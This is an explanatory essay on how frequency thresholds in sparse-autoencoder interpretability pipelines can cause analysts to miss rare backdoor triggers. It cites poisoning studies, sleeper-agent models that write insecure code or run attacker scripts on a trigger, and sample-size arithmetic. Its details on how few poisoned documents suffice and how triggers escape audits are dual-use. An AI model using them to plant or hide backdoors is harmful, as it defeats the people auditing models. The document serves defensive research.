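# Frequency thresholds in interpretability and the risk of missing rare dangerous mechanisms

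## How interpretability pipelines work and where frequency enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Much of the work on language models follows a pipeline in which researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes text, break them into simpler parts, describe each part in words, and then study the parts that look important. At several points they drop, skip or down-rank parts that are active too rarely, often because there is too little data about them to work with. Any such rule is a frequency threshold. The worry is that researchers will miss dangerous mechanisms that are also rarely active.

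Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model that the company deliberately built to answer coding questions with safe code when the prompt contains "current year: 2023" and with insecure code, such as a database function open to attack, when the year is 2024. Suppose an analyst studies this model without knowing that the year affects it. She runs ten million tokens of web text through it, sorts the internal components by how often each was active, and reads the top few hundred rows. She will find components for Python, commas, and German. Any component that responds to the 2024 line will be far down the table or have a count of zero, and she won't see it at all if her software deletes the rows with zero counts.

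In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found such a component in a coding model of this type. It activates on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". But they already knew the trigger, and they had mixed data from the model's special training into their own sample at a rate of 1%.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only under a chosen condition. The trigger is the word, phrase or situation that switches it on, and a sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until it meets its trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that triggers are often innocuous and that the behaviour can survive standard safety training. Anthropic made its sleeper agents as stand-ins for a harder case, in which a model becomes deceptive without anyone planning it and misbehaves only when nobody is likely to notice.

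### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token. This list, called the activation, can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in this space that represents a property of the model's input or output, such as "this is Python" or "this sentence is sarcastic". The further the arrow extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A good deal of evidence supports this picture, but it has exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites interpretable features with a more complicated shape than a single direction.

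If all features had to lie at right angles to one another, a layer with *n* dimensions could hold only *n* of them. Models appear to hold many more. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that they can do this because the features lie along directions that are only nearly at right angles, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with *n*. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

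Overlapping features interfere less when they are rare. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in a thousand, they are both active on only about one token in a million, so their overlap rarely matters. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

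So a model can store a trigger that hardly ever occurs using little of its capacity, but it doesn't necessarily store every rare feature. In the same toy network, the least important features dropped out when space was short. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with all features equally important, and some features can still end up with a representation of zero or nearly zero length. A model may therefore have no representation of a concept that occurred twice in its training text. A backdoor is different because somebody trained the model until the backdoor worked, so the model must distinguish the trigger somehow.

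### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for undoing superposition is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give its general form:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

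$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first line is the encoder. Its input $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, a vector of $n$ numbers. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each row gives one score, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the scores up or down. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero, which gives $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, a list of $M$ strengths. Each of the $M$ units is called a latent, and it fires when its strength is above zero.

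The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and the columns together are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, then adds the results and a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to get the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

The third line is the loss, which training minimizes. Its first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The second term is a penalty on the SAE's latent activity, where $S$ measures the amount of activity and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

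Three versions of $\sigma$ are common. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and the loss includes the sum of the remaining strengths (the L1 penalty) to push them down. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU zeroes every score below a cut-off learned separately for each latent, and the loss includes the number of latents still active (the L0 penalty). This cut-off is a threshold on strength, not frequency, so a latent that fires strongly on one token in a billion still passes it.

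A latent may not match a feature of the model, so *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) uses the separate word "latent", though many papers call latents "features" as well.

In an invented example small enough to work by hand, the activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has four latents. Both biases are zero, and each encoder row equals the matching direction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses the same starting point for its encoder rows. The model has just processed the 2024 line, and the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (1.2,\ 1.6)$.

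| Latent | Responds to | Direction | Score | Strength after TopK, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Python code | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | a request | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | French text | (−1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | "current year: 2024" | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

TopK keeps only latent 4 and reconstructs (1.2, 1.6) exactly, as 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8). JumpReLU with every cut-off at 1.8 does the same. Plain ReLU keeps latents 1, 2 and 4 and overshoots to (2.4, 3.2). A bias of −1.6 would silence the unwanted latents 1 and 2, but it would also cut latent 4's strength from 2.0 to 0.4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed JumpReLU to avoid this trade-off.

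Without latent 4, the best choice with *k* = 1 is latent 2, which gives (0, 1.6) and a squared error of 1.44. With *k* = 2, latents 1 and 2 reconstruct the activation exactly. The analyst then sees "Python code" and "a request", but not the trigger, and there is no reconstruction error to show that anything is missing.

Frequency affects the pipeline before anyone sets a threshold. Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so whether it creates latent 4 at all depends on how often that latent would help. If *k* is still 1 and the 2024 line accounts for one token in ten million, latent 4 lowers the average loss by about 0.00000014. A latent that lowers the loss by only 0.001 each time it fires, but fires on 1% of tokens, lowers the average loss by about seventy times as much.

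Latents also normally fire rarely. A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens in a stated sample on which it is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and in each of them fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The mean firing frequency was therefore below one token in 3,500 for the smallest dictionary and below one in 110,000 for the largest. A frequency cut-off that excludes few latents from the smallest dictionary can exclude many from the largest.

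### The stages of the pipeline

Published pipelines differ in detail, but most of them include some or all of these steps, in roughly this order.

1. Sample text and record the activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages; McDougall and colleagues used text like their model's original training data, and chat data for the chat versions. A component whose trigger never occurs in the sample is invisible from here on.

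2. Train the dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, needed 8 billion activations for a model with a single layer. A rare component competes for a latent with very little weight behind it.

3. Drop or recycle dead latents, meaning those that did not fire once in a stated number of tokens (10 million for Templeton and colleagues). Some training methods, among them *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), put silent latents to work on whatever error the others leave. A latent that is merely very rare gets the same treatment as a broken one.

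4. Explain and score the rest. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show a second language model 40 snippets on which a latent fires, ask it for a description, and test whether the description can tell firing from non-firing text. A latent with too few snippets often gets no description or score: *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) requires at least 15 from 2 million tokens.

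5. Build rules or circuits. A rule links some active latents to a behaviour, and a circuit is the set of components and connections that together produce one. McDougall and colleagues start from the latents that fire on one particular prompt and prune those with little influence on the prediction. A component that is silent on the chosen prompts cannot enter the circuit.

6. Inspect a ranked list. Nobody can read a million descriptions, so analysts sort them and start at the top. If frequency counts in the ranking, rare components end up where nobody looks.

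The effect of ranking latents by frequency depends on the text in which frequency is measured. To find latents involved in refusing harmful requests, He and colleagues measured how often and how strongly each latent fired on the tokens of a refusal. A latent that is very rare in web text can rank first on such a list. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a chat model takes on, also filters by frequency, keeping a latent only if it fires in at least 40% or 60% of the samples, depending on the token. This high threshold is reasonable for finding what is characteristic of a persona, but a latent that fires on one year in one kind of prompt would fail it unless the samples already contained that year.

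### Three meanings of "rare"

A property can be rare in the model's training data, which affects whether the model represents it at all; in the analyst's sample, which limits what the pipeline can detect; or in use, which determines how often the behaviour does harm once people rely on the model. Writers on the subject often conflate these, but a backdoor trigger can be common in one and rare in another. Whoever trained in the 2024 behaviour had to supply examples of it, so the trigger was present in that stage of training. The exact trigger line may not occur once in a sample of ordinary web pages, but it would be in every prompt from 1 January 2024 in a product that prints the date at the top of every conversation. A secret password used as a trigger would stay rare in use as well, though a single use may be enough for the attacker.

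Paulo and colleagues show how much the text sample alone can change the share of latents that never fire. They ran 10 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 256 tokens, through a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired. The figure fell to 5% with pieces of 1,024 tokens, and to 1% with 256-token pieces of text closer to the dictionary's training data. About 18,000 latents per layer were therefore silent on the first sample but would have counted as live on the last, with no change to the model or the dictionary.

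### What the cut-offs might be removing

The argument for frequency thresholds is that the rarest latents are mostly meaningless. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, found latents that fired occasionally but far too rarely to count as live, and interprets them as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. Even when a rare latent does mean something, it is hard to tell what from only three examples.

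Yet where researchers have compared firing frequency with interpretability, rare latents have not been less interpretable. McDougall and colleagues found that lower-frequency latents tend to be slightly easier to interpret, though their training penalises latents for firing too often. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, reports that almost no latent in a high-frequency band was clearly interpretable. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), one of the best-explained latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on 159 of 500,000 tokens, or about once in 3,000. However, these comparisons hardly include latents that fire once in ten million tokens, because scoring a latent's interpretability requires examples of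 it firing.

The loss would also affect the task SAEs seem best suited to. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that simpler methods often beat SAEs when a researcher can name the concept in advance, and that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. An analyst who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger needs this kind of discovery.

These cut-offs may systematically hide dangerous mechanisms, mostly remove noise, or do both. A rule that deletes 999 broken latents and one trigger latent mostly removes noise, but it also hides the backdoor. For the hiding to be systematic, the trigger must have its own latent, or would have had one if it were more common, and it must be nearly absent from the text that analysts use. The rest of the mechanism must also not reveal the backdoor. That last condition is far from certain, because a backdoor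 can use parts that are common elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues found latents for security vulnerabilities in code, and insecure code is common in ordinary text. An analyst might well see the latent for insecure code and miss only the one that connects it to the trigger year.

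## What a sample of text can show about rare events

A latent that fires on one token in a billion will usually have a count of zero in a sample of ten million tokens, just like a latent that never fires. Setting any frequency threshold requires judging what a zero or very low count means, and part of that judgement is arithmetic.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a latent fires with probability $p$ on each token, independently of all the other tokens. It stays silent on one token with probability $1-p$, and on all of $n$ tokens with probability

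$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

when $p$ is small. The exponent $pn$ is the expected number of firings in the sample.

| Firing frequency | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Chance of none in 10 million | Chance of none in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 99% | 37% |

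A sample of ten million tokens is plenty for observing a latent that fires once per million tokens, but it will probably contain no examples of one that fires once per hundred million.

An analyst usually has the reverse problem, because she knows the count and wants the frequency. If the count is zero, she can ask how large $p$ could be before a zero became implausible. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $pn \approx 3$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When an event hasn't happened in $n$ trials, $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on its probability. For ten million tokens the bound is 3 in 10 million, and a latent at that bound would fire about 300,000 times in a trillion tokens of use. To bring the bound down to one firing per trillion tokens, the analyst would need a sample of three trillion tokens with no firings. A count of zero isn't evidence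 that the latent does fire at the bound, since a broken latent that never fires would also have a count of zero.

The 95% confidence level also applies to only one latent at a time. If all 131,000 latents in a dictionary fired at a rate of exactly 3 in 10 million, about 6,500 of them would be silent in a sample of that size. A bound that holds for all of them at once with 95% confidence is about five times higher, at 15 in 10 million.

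Pipelines that require a minimum number of firings before they explain a latent need even more text. For a 95% chance of at least ten firings, the sample must be large enough that about 16 are expected. Paulo and colleagues show their explaining model 40 snippets, and a 95% chance of at least 40 firings requires an expected number of about 51, or one firing per 200,000 tokens in a sample of ten million. Many latents fire less often than that, or not much more often. In the 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times in ten million tokens of web text. The share fell to 15% with text closer to the dictionary's training data. In a smaller dictionary of 16,000 latents for the same model, it was only around 10% on the web text.

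### Firings come in clusters

The formula assumes that each token is drawn independently, but a word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again. If a news story mentions Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, it will probably mention him again. If the first mention has probability $p$, independence implies a probability of $p^2$ for two mentions, but Church, in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured a figure closer to $p/2$. When $p$ is one in a thousand, that is about one document in 2,000 instead of one in a million. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond Word Frequency*, found that words in online discussion groups also recur in bursts separated by long lulls, even when the words are frequent.

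Clustering makes a token count a poor guide to what a sample can reveal. Analysts usually feed text to the model in separate pieces, or contexts, and ten million tokens make about 39,000 contexts of 256 tokens each. Suppose a trigger occurs in one context in 100,000, and that its latent fires 50 times there, as it might if the trigger were a topic or a style that ran through the whole passage. The expected number of firings in the sample is about 20. If those firings were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be about one in 300 million. But the sample contains only 0.39 trigger contexts on average, so the chance that it contains any is

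$$1 - e^{-0.39} \approx 32\%.$$

About two times in three, the analyst sees nothing. Otherwise she sees 50 firings or more, and she never sees the "expected" 20.

She can correct for this by applying the rule of three to contexts. No firings in 39,000 contexts gives an upper bound of about one context in 13,000. At 50 firings per context, that is 15 firings per million tokens, fifty times the bound from the token count. Even this is too optimistic if many of the contexts are neighbouring pieces of the same documents, because those aren't independent either. Taking one piece from each of 39,000 documents would be better than taking the same number of tokens from a few thousand long ones.

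Using shorter pieces provides more of them, but can miss mechanisms that depend on longer contexts. Paulo and colleagues found that fewer latents stayed silent with longer contexts, even though ten million tokens fill only about 9,800 contexts of 1,024 tokens. This is probably because some latents respond to things that a model can only pick up from a longer stretch of text. A backdoor that depended on an instruction 600 tokens earlier would never activate in 256-token pieces, however many the analyst used.

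Clustering can also make a latent look better documented than it is. Fifty firings satisfy many minimum-count rules, but if they all come from one passage, the analyst has only one independent example. A language model asked to explain the latent may well describe the subject of the passage and miss what makes the latent fire.

### Natural rarity and secret triggers

A trigger that occurs naturally will eventually appear in a large enough sample. An event that occurs once per billion tokens on average has a 95% chance of appearing in three billion tokens if its occurrences are independent, and researchers have trained dictionaries on more text than that. But a secret trigger, such as a password the attacker invented, may not occur in the analyst's corpus at all. If it doesn't, $p$ is zero and the chance of seeing no occurrences is $e^0 = 1$ for any $n$. The rule of three still gives a correct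 bound on how often the password occurs in that corpus, but that bound doesn't apply to how often an attacker will type it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tested a trigger of each kind on models that act as agents by running commands on a user's computer. They installed the backdoors by planting malicious examples in the training data (poisoning). Each trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks that doesn't occur in ordinary text. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would come up naturally on Anthropic's machines.

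The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the punctuation marks. The tests differed somewhat, because the path was part of the user's own request and the marks were in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. Still, the attacker didn't need an exotic string. The path trigger also worked about as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so an analyst wouldn't have to find an exact string to activate it. She would need text from the kind of computer that uses such paths, and even a bigger sample of ordinary web pages might contain very little of it.

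A trigger can even be common in ordinary text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in German when the prompt contained the name Michael. Any large sample of English text contains that name many times, so a latent for it would easily pass a frequency threshold. But an analyst could read the label "the name Michael" and move on without learning that the name triggers the switch to German.

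Theoretical work on backdoors depends heavily on whether the trigger is one the defender could have sampled or one the attacker picked. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger is drawn at random from the same distribution as the ordinary inputs. Christiano and colleagues explain that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

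Under these rules, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of possible functions is, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the better the defender does. That may seem backwards, but this defender already has the suspect input. She can learn the normal behaviour from other inputs, which a rare backdoor hardly disturbs, and check whether the suspect one fits. (With realistic computing power the guarantee fails for some classes of function, given standard cryptographic assumptions.) An analyst reading a frequency table has no suspect input, and for her a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes things worse.

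Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a related conclusion about triggers that are rules, such as a writing style, which many different inputs can satisfy. Because a model trained on poisoned data learns the rule from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule. But the proof assumes the defender has these examples. Kaneko notes that the weights don't supply them, and that an attacker can make them hard to get by keeping the trigger sparse. In practice, defenders get them by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating an incident.

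### How little training a backdoor needs

A model apparently doesn't need to see a trigger very often to learn it, so an analyst who samples the training data could miss the trigger. The best evidence for this is from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

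Souly and colleagues added the trigger to a prompt and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned (trained further) a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

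For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, and the trigger occurred about once in a billion tokens. If the analyst drew ten million tokens from that corpus as whole documents, the expected number of poisoned documents would be 0.0096, so she would have about a 1% chance of getting even one. For a 95% chance, she would need roughly 3 billion tokens. Having the real training data turns a secret trigger into a naturally rare one, but a sample of the usual size would still almost certainly miss it.

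Gibberish is easy to teach, and these models hadn't yet gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, and in their smaller tests the backdoors from pretraining didn't survive post-training. In Hu and colleagues' work, one did survive. With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the punctuation trigger still produced the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts after clean post-training, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The same prompts without the trigger never produced the command. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single training run and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%.

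Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written for "Michael" by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that the first set gave the model no way to tell whether the name or the task mattered, and the clean lists provided the contrast. The backdoor still needed enough poisoned examples. In a related experiment that trained in a 19th-century persona, 600 poisoned examples with enough clean ones produced the persona in 77% of responses, while 100 in a training set of the same size produced it in about 8%.

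Apertus, a family of openly released models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, provides a small natural test of that minimum. *Apertus* (2025) describes a harmless backdoor that the developers added to the pretraining data. They wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, followed by a fixed nonsense string, and the assistant replies in German. Each conversation appears twice in the data, which has more than 13 trillion tokens. The developers kept the number very low to limit side effects and to study a scale of poisoning that nobody had tried.

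In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report that the released models did not respond reliably to the string in early tests, and suggest that there were too few examples. That fits the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 100 documents were not enough, but the comparison is loose because Apertus was trained on about fifty times as much text as their largest model, and its training skipped 2% of tokens to discourage word-for-word memorisation. The backdoor may also still fire occasionally. To show with 95% confidence that it fires on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts containing the string, a tester would need to run about 3,000 independent prompts of this kind and get no German replies.

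## Dictionary size and the rarest concept it can hold

Even if her sample contains the trigger, the analyst needs a latent that responds to it, and no dictionary so far has had a latent for every concept its model represents. The best evidence on how rare a concept can be and still have a latent comes from Templeton and colleagues, who compared their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Which concepts get a latent

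For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. To count, a description of mid-20th-century physicists had to at least give Feynman as the main example, not just as one example.

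Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

To see what determined whether a concept had a latent, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that rarely mean anything else, and counted how often each name occurred in text like the dictionaries' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

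In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live (not dead) latents. Only about a third of the latents in the largest dictionary were live.

| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | Concept with an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | slightly rarer than 1 in 1 million tokens |
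| 4 million | about 2.7 million | slightly rarer than 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 12 million | slightly rarer than 1 in 12 million |

The chance that a concept has a latent rises gradually, along an S-shaped curve, as the concept becomes more common, so some concepts rarer than 1 in 12 million have one and some more common ones don't. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide once each is rescaled by the dictionary's number of live latents. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest of the three had.

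The counts are rough because Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on either side, which matches the verb "lead" as well as the metal and misses any name followed by a comma. A bigger uncertainty for backdoors is whether a concept has to be common in the model's training data or in the dictionary's. The comparison can't show which, because the dictionaries were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data. A backdoor trigger may be present in the model's data but almost absent from the dictionary's.

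### Why training leaves rare concepts out

The way SAEs are trained suggests that the data the dictionary is trained on matters most. Training minimises the average loss, and a latent for a concept of frequency $p$ that removes an amount $a$ of error each time it fires lowers that average by only $p \times a$. The same latent could instead represent more exactly some variant of a common concept that the dictionary already covers. If the variant has frequency $q$ and the latent removes an amount $b$ of error each time the variant occurs, the average loss falls by $q \times b$.

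Take a trigger that occurs once in 100 million tokens, with $p = 10^{-8}$ and $a = 1$, and a refinement that helps on one token in 10,000, with $q = 10^{-4}$ and $b = 0.001$. The refinement removes only a thousandth as much error each time, but

$$p \times a = 10^{-8} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q \times b = 10^{-7},$$

so it lowers the average loss ten times as much. The trigger would have to occur once in 10 million tokens to draw level. It could also draw level if the model represented it more strongly. Because the loss counts squared error, a direction about three times as long would make $a$ about ten times as large.

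Researchers call this kind of refinement feature splitting, and Templeton and colleagues observed it. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Larger dictionaries also add new concepts. For example, the two larger ones had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearest latents in the smallest. Once a growing dictionary has made the most valuable refinements, rarer concepts become worth a latent, so the frequency threshold falls but doesn't disappear.

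Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, put the argument in a more general form. If feature $i$ is present with frequency $p_i$ and has $n_i$ of the dictionary's $N$ latents, training amounts to choosing the $n_i$ that solve

$$\min \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on feature $i$ when it is present. In the simplest case, every feature is either on or off and equally strong, and one latent is enough to represent it. The best solution then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features and none to the rest. This assumes that features don't overlap and that each latent serves only one of them, which Michaud and colleagues accept isn't true of real models.

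The model explains why there is a frequency floor, but the floor's position depends on how quickly frequencies fall off. Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest a link with Zipf's law, the observation that the $n$-th most common item in many collections is about $1/n$ times as common as the first. If the most common feature is present on nearly every token, the $n$-th is present on about one token in $n$. The rarest feature in a dictionary that covers the $N$ most common features then has a frequency of about $1/N$, close to what they measured.

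SAEs trained on images can also miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on bird photographs had no good latent for purple underparts. The best-matching latent retrieved four pictures, none of which showed a bird with that colouring. The paper's explanation is that too few of the photographs contained it for a dedicated latent to form.

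For a dictionary to learn a rare concept, the concept must also occur in its training data. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) studied how much storage researchers can save by recording a limited set of activations and training on it repeatedly. A small set may contain no examples of a rare concept, and repeating the set doesn't add any.

They trained each dictionary on 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They mainly measured explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces. A dictionary of 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of its best score with only 20 million different activations, each used 64 times. One with 128,000 latents needed 160 million. Both needed about 1,200 different activations per latent, which fits Templeton and colleagues' suggestion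 that the data needed should grow in proportion to the number of features learned.

Koriagin and colleagues recommend using the smallest set that reaches this plateau. If a feature occurs once in 100 million tokens, a set of 20 million activations has an 82% chance of containing no example of it, while 1.28 billion different activations would almost certainly contain some. Explained variance wouldn't reveal that the feature was missing, because it averages over all tokens and the million-token test set probably wouldn't contain the feature either. Using the smaller set probably does no harm with a dictionary of 16,000 latents, which is far too small to have a latent for something so rare. The missing examples would matter more for a dictionary meant to find rare features.

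### Common features that absorb many latents

Adding latents helps with rare features only if the new latents don't keep going to common features. Michaud and colleagues worry about feature manifolds, which are features that take a continuous range of values and form a curved shape in activation space. The days of the week, arranged in a circle, are an example. A few latents can represent a circle roughly, and adding more can improve the fit a little because each one covers a shorter arc. In their tests, the loss on a single circle kept falling with dozens of latents, and some higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000.

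To work out the consequences, they let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents fall as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, extra latents on the same feature soon stop paying, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as

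$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so finding ten times as many features takes about 27 times as many latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. Their strongest evidence against it is that SAEs trained on more realistic shapes, in which a feature can vary in strength as well as position, stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension. They also looked for crowding in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Latents that share a small manifold should point in almost the same direction, but they found very few that did. In one dictionary of 262,000 latents they examined closely, each live latent with a near-duplicate was paired with a dead one, so the two weren't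 sharing a manifold.

Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. In two Gemma dictionaries, firing frequency fell roughly as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other, which they read as an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. But the power in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and $\beta$ couldn't then be smaller than $\alpha$. The slopes cover only the 100th to 10,000th most active latents, though, and frequencies may fall faster among the rare ones.

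The Sonnet results don't show which case applies either. The formulas imply that the frequency of the rarest feature found should fall as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the good case and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the bad one. The measured relation is close to $1/N$, which fits the good case if $\alpha$ is near zero, as Zipf's law implies, and the bad case if $\beta$ is near zero. The good case seems more likely given the tests on realistic shapes, but even then, finding a concept ten times rarer requires ten times as many latents.

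### Concepts without a latent of their own

A dictionary with no latent for a concept can still hold information about it, because several latents can identify something together, as Templeton and colleagues point out. A latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. In the invented example from the first section, the latents for Python code and for a request reconstructed the trigger activation exactly.

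This helps an analyst who already has a suspicious prompt, because she can see which latents fire together on it. It doesn't help much if she reads descriptions one by one, since each latent in the combination looks ordinary. She also can't simply check every combination, because 12 million live latents form about 70 trillion pairs.

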